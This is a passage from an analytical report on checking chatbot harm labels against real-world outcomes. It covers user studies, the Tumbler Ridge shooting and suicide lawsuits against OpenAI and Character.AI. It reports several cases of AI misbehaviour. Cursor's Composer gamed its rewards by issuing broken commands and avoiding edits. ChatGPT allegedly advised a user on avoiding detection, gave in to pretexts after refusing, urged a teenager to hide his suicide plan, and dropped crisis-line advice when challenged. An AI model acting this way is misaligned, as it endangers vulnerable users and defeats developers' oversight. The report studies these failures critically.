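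Knowing the outcome can also make a rater less fair. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites research going back to 1975 on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Other researchers have reported similar shifts in language models. A rater who knows that a patient had a stroke may condemn advice that was reasonable given what anyone could have known at the time. The bias could matter a lot in medicine, though it matters little when the error is plain, as when a television lacks 8K.

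### Following up real advice

The simulation also has to predict correctly whether people act on what they read. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even when automated graders considered the advice high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it. People may overstate how much advice they followed, but it seems safe to assume that many users act on what a chatbot tells them.

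The trial also measured a real outcome, well-being. At the follow-up, people who had received personal advice were no better or worse off than the control group. The control group provides the base rate that complaints lack, because it shows how people fare without the advice.

But the trial could not test whether replies labelled "harmful" would have caused harm, because an automated grader checked every reply before delivery and the researchers replaced any that it flagged. They later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. Replacing the replies was the right way to treat the participants, but it means that nobody knows what those 22 people would have done after reading them. The trial could in principle reveal harms from replies that the grader passed,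 though a single conversation with each of about 2,300 people is unlikely to catch a rare one.

### Signs of regret in real conversations

Some users return to a chat and report what happened. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for such reports in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They used a tool that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. They studied "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

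The language model Claude Opus 4.5 first rated each relevant conversation's potential to do this, from "none" to "severe". These ratings are harm labels because they describe what a conversation could lead to. The most common severe rating was for potential false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. When the potential was moderate or severe, the model then looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

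It found signs of real distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (roughly 720) and of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270), but none of value judgments. In the action cases, users had typically sent a message drafted by Claude to a partner, relative or love interest and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In the belief cases, users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief.

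Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because many people who regret something never return to the same conversation to say so. That is plausible, but classifier errors could also make the figures too high. About 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort actions. If the classifier wrongly found signs of real harm in 1% of them, about 130 of the 270 cases would be mistakes. The published validation does not rule this out. More than 95% of the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

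The signs of real harm give the labels some support. They were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it, which the researchers had expected to increase the risk. The study cannot show how many of the labels were false alarms, since a user who didn't mention harm may still have been harmed. It also cannot detect harms that the labels missed, because the model searched for signs of real harm only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe.

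Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but still above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. Anthropic cautions in its summary that people who give ratings may not be typical users, and that they tend to rate conversations that stand out.

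As in the shopping result, people approve at first and disapprove once they know what happened. But the comparison is partly circular, because the signs of distorted action often include expressions of regret, and a user who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is likely to press thumbs-down. The finding on false beliefs is more troubling for outcome evidence in general, because waiting for the outcome helps only if the person recognises it as bad.

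Real training also seems less vulnerable to flattery than the shopping experiment suggests. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the full set. The reward model therefore did not favour disempowering replies, as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage them.

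### Training on outcomes that really happened

Developers already train some models on real consequences when those consequences appear quickly and are easy to record. The software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a test with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Most of this feedback arrives within an hour, and none of it is about injuries.

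Training on real outcomes created its own loopholes. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. In both cases Composer avoided a bad score by keeping its work from being scored. Cursor noticed the second problem because it monitored how often Composer edited code, and it fixed both by changing the rewards. A chatbot trained on reports of harm might similarly learn to refuse too much, or to give advice that is hard to connect to its consequences.

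Longer delays are easier to handle in a simulation. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses simulated businesses. Researchers restore a business to a chosen morning and let a model continue from there four times, with the same history and the same later chance events, so that differences in the result come from the model's decisions. Hospitals can't rerun a patient's case this way to see what would have happened without a chatbot's advice.

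Forecasting questions have real outcomes that become known only later. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known, showing it only articles from before each event. If the model gave an event probability p, its reward was log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. This reward penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, a forecast of 90% earns about −0.1 if it is right and −2.3 if it is wrong.

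On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the model's Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model did barely better than answering 50% to every question, which would score 0.25. The events took days to weeks to resolve, but the researchers trained on past events, so they did not have to wait.

This method avoids selective labels because an election has a result whatever a model predicts. But advice can change the outcome, and a reply that was never given has no outcome to observe. Developers could still use the method to train a model judge to predict which delivered replies will be followed by harm, but they would need thousands of conversations with known outcomes, including many in which nothing went wrong.

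## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an abuse investigation judged by its outcome

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for breaking its rules on violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people. OpenAI now says it would report the same account. Companies seldom learn what banned users do next, so this is a rare case in which a company can compare its earlier judgment with a known outcome, though the judgment was about a user and not about ChatGPT's replies.

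### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI found the account through an automated system that looks for misuse. In a letter to the Canadian government dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had violated the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. It did not refer the account to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

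In late February, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to call the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises the Journal's findings. OpenAI said its threshold for referring a user to police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

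After the ban, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return failed to detect the account, and OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public.

On the day of the attack, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Afterwards, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) with information about her use of ChatGPT.

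### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

Relatives of the victims, survivors, the province and the local school district have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) put the number of lawsuits at 41 in November. No court has yet tested the allegations. The plaintiffs' claims in the table come from Infobae, NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI's answers come from its letter, its court filings and its statements to reporters.

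| Question | OpenAI's position | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI do in June 2025? | It banned the account and did not alert the police. | The same. |
| How serious did the account look? | It did not meet the threshold for a referral. | Two employees who reviewed it saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. |
| Who decided against a referral? | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was not involved. | Company leaders overruled the safety team, and the decision was in Lehane's hands. |
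| Why? | Political and public-relations factors played no part. | The company put its reputation ahead of safety. |
| What about the second account? | The detection system missed it. | OpenAI failed to act when she returned. |
| Was ChatGPT itself at fault? | ChatGPT is an online service, so the law on defective products does not apply. | GPT-4o was a defective product that reinforced violent thoughts. |

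In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, in a letter that called an apology "necessary" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). An apology is not an admission of legal liability. In a column for the Korean outlet iNews24, the lawyer Jung Ho-sun (2026) lists three things not yet proved: how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral, and whether a referral would have stopped the attack.

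The dispute about the reviewers matters most for harm labels. If two of them saw a credible threat, reading the conversations was enough to detect the danger, and the mistake came later, when someone rejected their advice. If nobody did, the reviewers missed the danger. The Journal's report suggests that at least some employees were worried. But according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary, the group that debated the case also decided not to call the police, while the plaintiffs blame the company's leaders. Written records from June 2025 could settle the dispute.

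### What the shooting corrected

If anything, the shooting supports OpenAI's judgment that the account violated its policy on violence. But the shooting called into question the decision not to refer the account. That decision could have been wrong because OpenAI misapplied its threshold for referral or because the threshold was too high.

The dates are some evidence that the threshold was too high. The attack came about eight months after the June ban, so it was not imminent at the time. Even a reviewer who knew the date of the attack could have concluded that the case failed a test of imminence. This holds even if the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. But the shooter may have been close to a different attack in June. According to Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney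 general*, which describes reporting by Mother Jones, the shooter had used the banned account to discuss attacking a famous shopping mall.

According to O'Leary, the revision made the criteria more flexible, so a user does not have to state a target, means or time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account from June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

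OpenAI still required an imminent and credible risk in April 2026, so the basic test has barely changed. The main change is that a reviewer may now infer a risk without finding a detailed plan. This is probably sensible, because people who intend violence have no reason to give a chatbot a complete plan. But OpenAI's public description is short, and an outsider could not use it to decide a real case.

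The second account was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI had already banned this user and she got access anyway. Better harm labels would not have prevented that. OpenAI could have found the weakness without waiting for an attack, by having testers try to return after a ban.

### Did the shooting cause the change?

O'Leary's letter suggests that the shooting was at most part of the reason OpenAI revised its criteria. She wrote it 16 days after the attack and said OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the revision began before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about when the changes took effect.

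If the new criteria were in force by November 2025, the June account would have qualified for a referral three months before the attack, and OpenAI could have found it by rechecking its old cases. If the criteria took effect only after the attack, OpenAI would have had no such opportunity. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is consistent with either date, because O'Leary attributes this partly to "continued learnings", which may include lessons from the shooting.

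Other promises clearly came after the attack. OpenAI said it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, and periodically reassess its automated systems' thresholds. The immediate cause seems to have been political pressure, as Canadian ministers had met OpenAI two days before the letter and said they were disappointed. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, was still dissatisfied afterwards, saying in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments.

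### What ChatGPT wrote

For seven months after the attack, the public had evidence about the user and about OpenAI's handling of her, but almost none about what ChatGPT had said to her. In September, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general at the time, said the province had asked for the records and OpenAI had refused. The police had better access, since the RCMP said that every company it had asked for data had complied.

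Later in September, Mother Jones published excerpts from the conversations. It published another report, *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), in November. According to the magazine, ChatGPT gave advice about gun accessories, wrote violent scenarios and told Van Rootselaar how to avoid being flagged again. It refused some requests at first, but complied when she repeated them or called them hypothetical.

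If the excerpts are accurate, some of these replies clearly conflict with OpenAI's policy against helping with violence. A reviewer could have read them in December 2025, before the shooting, and labelled them harmful. The shooting gave reporters and lawyers a reason to examine this one person's conversations, out of hundreds of millions of users. An outcome can therefore help people find harmful replies even when it doesn't prove that the replies caused it.

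It is much harder to show that the replies contributed to the deaths, though there is some evidence that they did. US prosecutors say Van Rootselaar described several gun accessories to another person and used some of them in the attack, and Mother Jones found that she had asked ChatGPT about similar items. But that person, a Washington state resident, is charged with conspiracy to commit murder for allegedly giving her advice and money over the last six months. The two allegedly talked every day on Discord, a messaging platform. The accused has pleaded not guilty, and ChatGPT does not appear in the court documents. Van Rootselaar also had a history of behavioural problems and psychiatric hospitalisations.

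OpenAI said in its November filing that she sent ChatGPT about 30 messages a day on average between January and October 2025, but only about three a day from November. It also said that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT helped to plan the details of the final attack, but it could still have helped her earlier, with weapons or with her general intention to kill.

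The excerpts are also a selection from a much larger record, which the province and the school district say has more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. Most of it may soon be public. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in California who oversees the lawsuits, ordered its release on 3 December 2026, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had argued for keeping it sealed, citing the continuing police investigation among other reasons.

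Readers of the full record could check whether the excerpts are typical and how often ChatGPT refused. However, the judge allowed redactions of tactical advice and of guidance on making explosives or other weapons. These redactions are a sensible precaution, but they will hide from the public some of the replies most likely to have contributed to the attack.

### Hindsight and false alarms

Everyone who now reads the conversations from June 2025 knows that the user later killed eight people. Hindsight bias could make an ambiguous message look like an obvious warning. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same weakness, because the people who made it knew the outcome.

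A blind test would be more convincing. OpenAI could mix the account with several hundred others that it flagged in the same months, remove identifying details, and ask reviewers to apply the new criteria. Reviewers may still recognise the case, because parts of the conversations are now public. The test would show whether they refer this account and how many others they refer with it.

The employees who debated the case in June 2025 did not know what would happen, so hindsight cannot explain their concern. If the records show that they recommended a referral, this would be good evidence that the account looked dangerous before the attack. But it would still be important to know how often they made the same recommendation about users who never hurt anyone, because a reviewer who wanted to refer every flagged account would also have been right about this one.

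More referrals will almost certainly mean more false alarms, since serious violence is rare even among people who write about it. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, cited two precedents. Systems that report child sexual abuse material have flagged parents who photographed their child in the bath, and no-fly lists have barred innocent people who then struggled to clear their names. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) favours stronger regulation but warns that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police.

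A simple formula shows what a company needs to know to set the threshold well. Referring an account is worthwhile if

p · e · H > C,

where p is the chance that the user will commit serious violence if nobody intervenes, e is the chance that a referral would prevent it, H is the harm done by the violence, and C is the average cost of a referral. That cost includes police time, lost privacy and the damage to people who come under suspicion wrongly.

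The shooting is vivid evidence that H is enormous, which nobody doubted. It provides little evidence about p, except that p is above zero for accounts like this one, and it leaves e unknown. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." That is possible, but Castanet reported that police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A referral might have persuaded them to act, or it might have led to one more visit that changed nothing. Bruno also cautions against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack.

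### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI has since reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters, which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how many users or conversations it had screened. The total therefore doesn't show whether the revised criteria produced more referrals, or whether the referrals were right.

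OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. In one case, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The other case concerned cyberstalking in Florida.

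The Brazilian case may be a real success, but it is weak evidence about the 200 referrals. Counting back 54 days from his release puts the arrest around 20 June, so the referral was probably made in the previous quarter. Even if both cases were clear successes, they would not show how the other referrals turned out. OpenAI chose which cases to publicize, and a company is unlikely to publicize a mistaken referral, such as one that sent police to a novelist's home.

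Even with better statistics, it would sometimes be unclear whether a referral was necessary. When the police intervene and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or there may never have been a serious plan. This resembles the problem of selective labels, because a referral can change the outcome that would be used to judge it.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It says the report will cover how well its safeguards work and include "relevant data", but it has not committed to publishing what happened after its referrals.

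### What follow-up could show

For referred accounts, the most useful information would be what the police found, such as weapons and a written plan, a frightened family, a teenager writing a horror story, or nobody at the address. None of these findings proves what the user would have done, but together they would show roughly how many referrals were false alarms, without OpenAI having to wait years for an attack that might never come.

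Accounts that OpenAI banned but did not refer could help researchers estimate p. Nobody reported these users on the basis of their chats, so their later behaviour is closer to what happens without a referral. Researchers would need to match the accounts to arrests or convictions, which raises privacy problems and is impossible if an account holder gave a false name. Without such a study, OpenAI is likely to hear about only the most newsworthy cases. It learned about Van Rootselaar because her name was in the news, but it would probably never find out if another banned user assaulted a relative.

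The change in criteria offers a way to estimate e. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would presumably have referred some users whom it had earlier only banned. Researchers could compare these users with similar ones whom it referred after the change. Less violence in the referred group would suggest that referrals help. Mass shootings are too rare for this comparison, so it would have to use more common outcomes such as assaults and weapons offences. Changes to ChatGPT or to the flagging system could distort the result. The comparison also requires the date the new criteria took effect, which OpenAI did not give Global News.

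A simpler step is to review old cases. CityNews reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had been asked to re-examine accounts it had flagged earlier and make sure the RCMP was told about those that qualified. Such a review could find people who are still dangerous. OpenAI could also count the old cases that meet the new criteria but failed the previous test, which would show how many more reports the new criteria produce. Police could probably handle 50 more, but OpenAI would need a narrower rule if there were 50,000.

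Reviewers who have Tumbler Ridge in mind may look for users who resemble Van Rootselaar and miss a future attacker who writes differently. Having them study a larger set of past cases, including harmless ones, would make that mistake less likely.

### Lawsuits and legislation

Families of victims filed the first seven lawsuits in April 2026. Survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026), and British Columbia sued on 21 September. Some plaintiffs want OpenAI to change its procedures as well as pay damages. One lawsuit, over the injuries of a 12-year-old girl, seeks an order requiring OpenAI to prevent people it has banned for violent misuse from using ChatGPT and to alert law enforcement, according to KQED's *OpenAI Back in Court Over Canada School Shooter’s Use of ChatGPT*.

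OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company says much of the evidence about causation is there, with the police, mental health providers and school officials. This argument serves OpenAI's interests, but a California court would indeed struggle to determine what the RCMP would have done with a referral. Judge Corley is due to hear the request on 17 December.

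In November OpenAI added further arguments for dismissal. It says the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that psychotherapists' duty to warn about a patient's credible threats should not apply to OpenAI. If the judge accepts these arguments, the cases could end without any finding on whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable.

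If the plaintiffs win, companies may become more careful about referrals, but they may also screen fewer conversations, because according to Jung a company that screens may carry more responsibility than one that never looks. Less screening would leave fewer early judgments to compare with later events. Jung suggests fixing in advance who makes the decision and on what criteria, and keeping a record that nobody can alter afterwards.

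Canadian privacy law does not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, according to Global News. In response to O'Leary's letter, David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called for a national minimum reporting threshold and argued that companies could not be trusted to set their own. The federal government's main proposal is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) explains that the bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

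The bill could also produce better evidence about outcomes. Bruno says companies would have to publish safety plans that include evidence of whether their measures work, and a new Digital Safety Commission would supervise them. Bruno wants Parliament to also require companies to document serious failures and report whether their changes reduce harm. The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

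## Lawsuits over suicides: what litigation reveals about outputs

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, and on 26 August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. A lawsuit like *Raine v. OpenAI* presents dated, quoted replies alongside a known death, a link that most complaints lack, but no jury has yet decided whether the replies contributed to the death.

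### What the Raines allege

Edelson PC's amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, gives the family's account. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The Raines allege that GPT-4o gave him information about suicide methods. They also quote a message saying he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, and a reply urging him to keep it hidden.

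If the quotation is accurate, a reviewer could have labelled that reply harmful without knowing about the death. Other replies are harder to judge because they were simply warm. ChatGPT sympathised, asked how he felt and kept him talking.

The Raines say OpenAI's policy encouraged this. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood", and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. An annotator who followed such a policy might have approved many of the replies the family blames. Comparing annotators would not reveal the mistake, because it would be in the policy they were all following.

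The complaint also criticises OpenAI's tests. The Raines read the GPT-5 System Card as showing that GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in tests that used whole conversations. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, according to the complaint.

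### Flags without action

The complaint also includes scores from OpenAI's moderation system, which rates messages and images for content such as self-harm. According to Edelson PC, the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. Tech Policy Press reported the same counts from the original complaint.

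It is unclear how the lawyers got these scores. They published them on the day they sued, probably before OpenAI had to hand over any internal records. The complaint attributes one score to the Moderation API, the scoring service that OpenAI offers to other companies. The lawyers may therefore have run Adam's messages through that service after his death. If so, the scores show how the classifier would have rated his messages, but not that anyone at OpenAI received a warning.

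If OpenAI's live system did produce the scores, many of its labels were right but led to no action. OpenAI needed a rule for acting on flags, such as sending an account to a trained reviewer after ten high-scoring messages in a week. Retraining the classifier would not have helped much. An accuracy test cannot detect this kind of failure to act, because it only checks whether the labels are right.

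Some of the inaction was deliberate. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. A reasonable argument for this policy is that people who fear a visit from the police may stop asking for help. But milder responses were possible, and the next month OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress.

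At least one label was plainly wrong. The last image Adam uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm. Months of earlier messages made its meaning clear, but a classifier that scores each image separately cannot use them.

### Carrier v. OpenAI

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother sued in June 2026. The complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025, and that OpenAI never flagged these conversations for human review or ended any of them. Unlike the Raines' complaint, it gives no moderation scores.

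The two cases may differ less than they seem to. A classifier could have given Alice's messages high scores without sending any of them to a person. An outsider can't tell whether the classifier missed a danger or the company ignored it, because the conversation continues either way. OpenAI's internal records could show which happened, and therefore whether to improve the classifier or change what happens after a flag. Litigation is one of the few ways to make a company produce such records.

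The complaint also shows why labeling replies one at a time is risky. In 2024 ChatGPT told Alice to call a helpline and talk to someone she trusted, and her mother's lawyers accept that this was appropriate. In 2025 GPT-4o suggested a crisis line again, and a reviewer who saw only that suggestion would have approved it. But when Alice objected, GPT-4o agreed with her criticisms of crisis lines and dropped the suggestion.

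### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the filing cites Adam's statement to ChatGPT that he had had risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. This is a serious argument about causation, because a person with that history is at higher risk with or without a chatbot, but it is a weaker defence of ChatGPT's replies, since a reckless reply is more dangerous to someone already vulnerable.

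OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. The family's lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's replies, which may include many of the times it told him to seek help. Both counts could be correct, and neither shows how many replies were harmful. Somebody would have to label the whole transcript to find out.

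A user can receive many unsafe replies even when a high percentage are safe. If a user receives 2,000 replies about suicide and 95% are safe, 100 are unsafe. Developers usually report the percentage, which doesn't show how many unsafe replies someone receives over a long crisis.

In the filing, OpenAI also argues that Adam broke the terms of use. Gizmodo lists three alleged violations: he lacked parental permission, he used ChatGPT for self-harm, and he bypassed its safety measures. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's claim that his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" caused or contributed to the harm. The alleged violations may matter in court, but they matter little for testing harm labels, because OpenAI knows that teenagers and people in crisis use its product. The claim about bypassing is more useful, because if a pretext was enough to get past a refusal, developers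 should test that pretext.

OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. A fuller public record would help outsiders judge both sides' selections.

OpenAI has also responded to some of these lawsuits by saying that the model involved has been discontinued. Its spokesman made this point in a case about medication advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. GPT-4o's withdrawal in February 2026 limits what these cases can reveal about current models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's labels were right in 2025, and it doesn't apply to every lawsuit.

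Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claims that conversations about Stoicism turned towards nihilism, and that ChatGPT alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life 23 days before he died. They say he had no history of mental illness.

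A reviewer would probably approve most of the replies about Stoic philosophy if they read each one alone. If the family is right, the harm came from three months of such replies, and labels on individual replies would miss it. But hindsight is a particular danger here, because someone who knows the outcome can find a dark meaning in almost anything an ancient philosopher wrote about death.

### Filings, settlements and verdicts

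How much a lawsuit shows depends on how far the case has gone, though people often cite lawsuits as if they were all one kind of evidence.

| Stage | Who has tested the facts | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Only the plaintiffs and their lawyers | The quoted conversation probably exists. The cause is an allegation. |
| Ruling on a request to dismiss | Nobody, because the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true | The law allows a claim of this kind. |
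| Settlement | Nobody in public | Both sides preferred a deal to a trial. |
| Verdict | A jury or judge, after hearing both sides | The plaintiff did or did not prove the case for this person. |

A plaintiff can file a complaint without much proof. In October 2026 a man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. According to Hindustan Times, prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her in April for lack of evidence.

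The best-known ruling came in a case against Character.AI, a company whose app lets users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. According to Winston & Strawn's summary, she claims that his mental health declined after he began using the app and that he died less than a year later. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the companies' free-speech argument at that stage.

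That ruling treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. This limits what a win on that theory could show about harm labels. For example, a jury might find the app defective because it had no proper age check, without deciding whether any particular reply was harmful.

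No jury heard the Garcia case. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it, along with lawsuits from families in other states, and did not disclose the terms. A simple calculation shows why a settlement reveals little about the facts. Suppose that a company thinks it will lose with probability p, would then pay damages D, and would spend L on the trial whatever the result. It saves money on average by settling for any sum below

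p·D + L.

If a company faces $3 million in trial costs and would owe $20 million if it lost, it should be willing to pay up to $4 million to settle, even with a 95% chance of winning. Bad publicity gives it a further reason to pay. Families with strong cases also settle, because a trial would be painful. A settlement can also keep internal records out of public view, and those records may be the best evidence about the labels.

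### The California proceeding

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides and delusions are now in one California proceeding, separate from the federal cases over Tumbler Ridge. San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) created the proceeding on 3 February by coordinating twelve cases. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a trial judge was assigned, and in the meantime nobody could ask the court to force the release of more evidence.

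Thirty-three coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman on 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None had reached a verdict. A central dispute, as in the Tumbler Ridge cases, is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

The number of lawsuits nearly tripled in ten months, but that does not show that harm tripled. Other families learn from news about early cases that they can sue, and lawyers with one case look for more. The count also includes suits by living users, who brought three of the first eight cases proposed for coordination. The other five concerned people who had died. One event can lead to several lawsuits. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut, her estate sued OpenAI in state court and his estate sued in federal court. In April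 2026, The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that the federal case could go ahead.

### What legal causation requires

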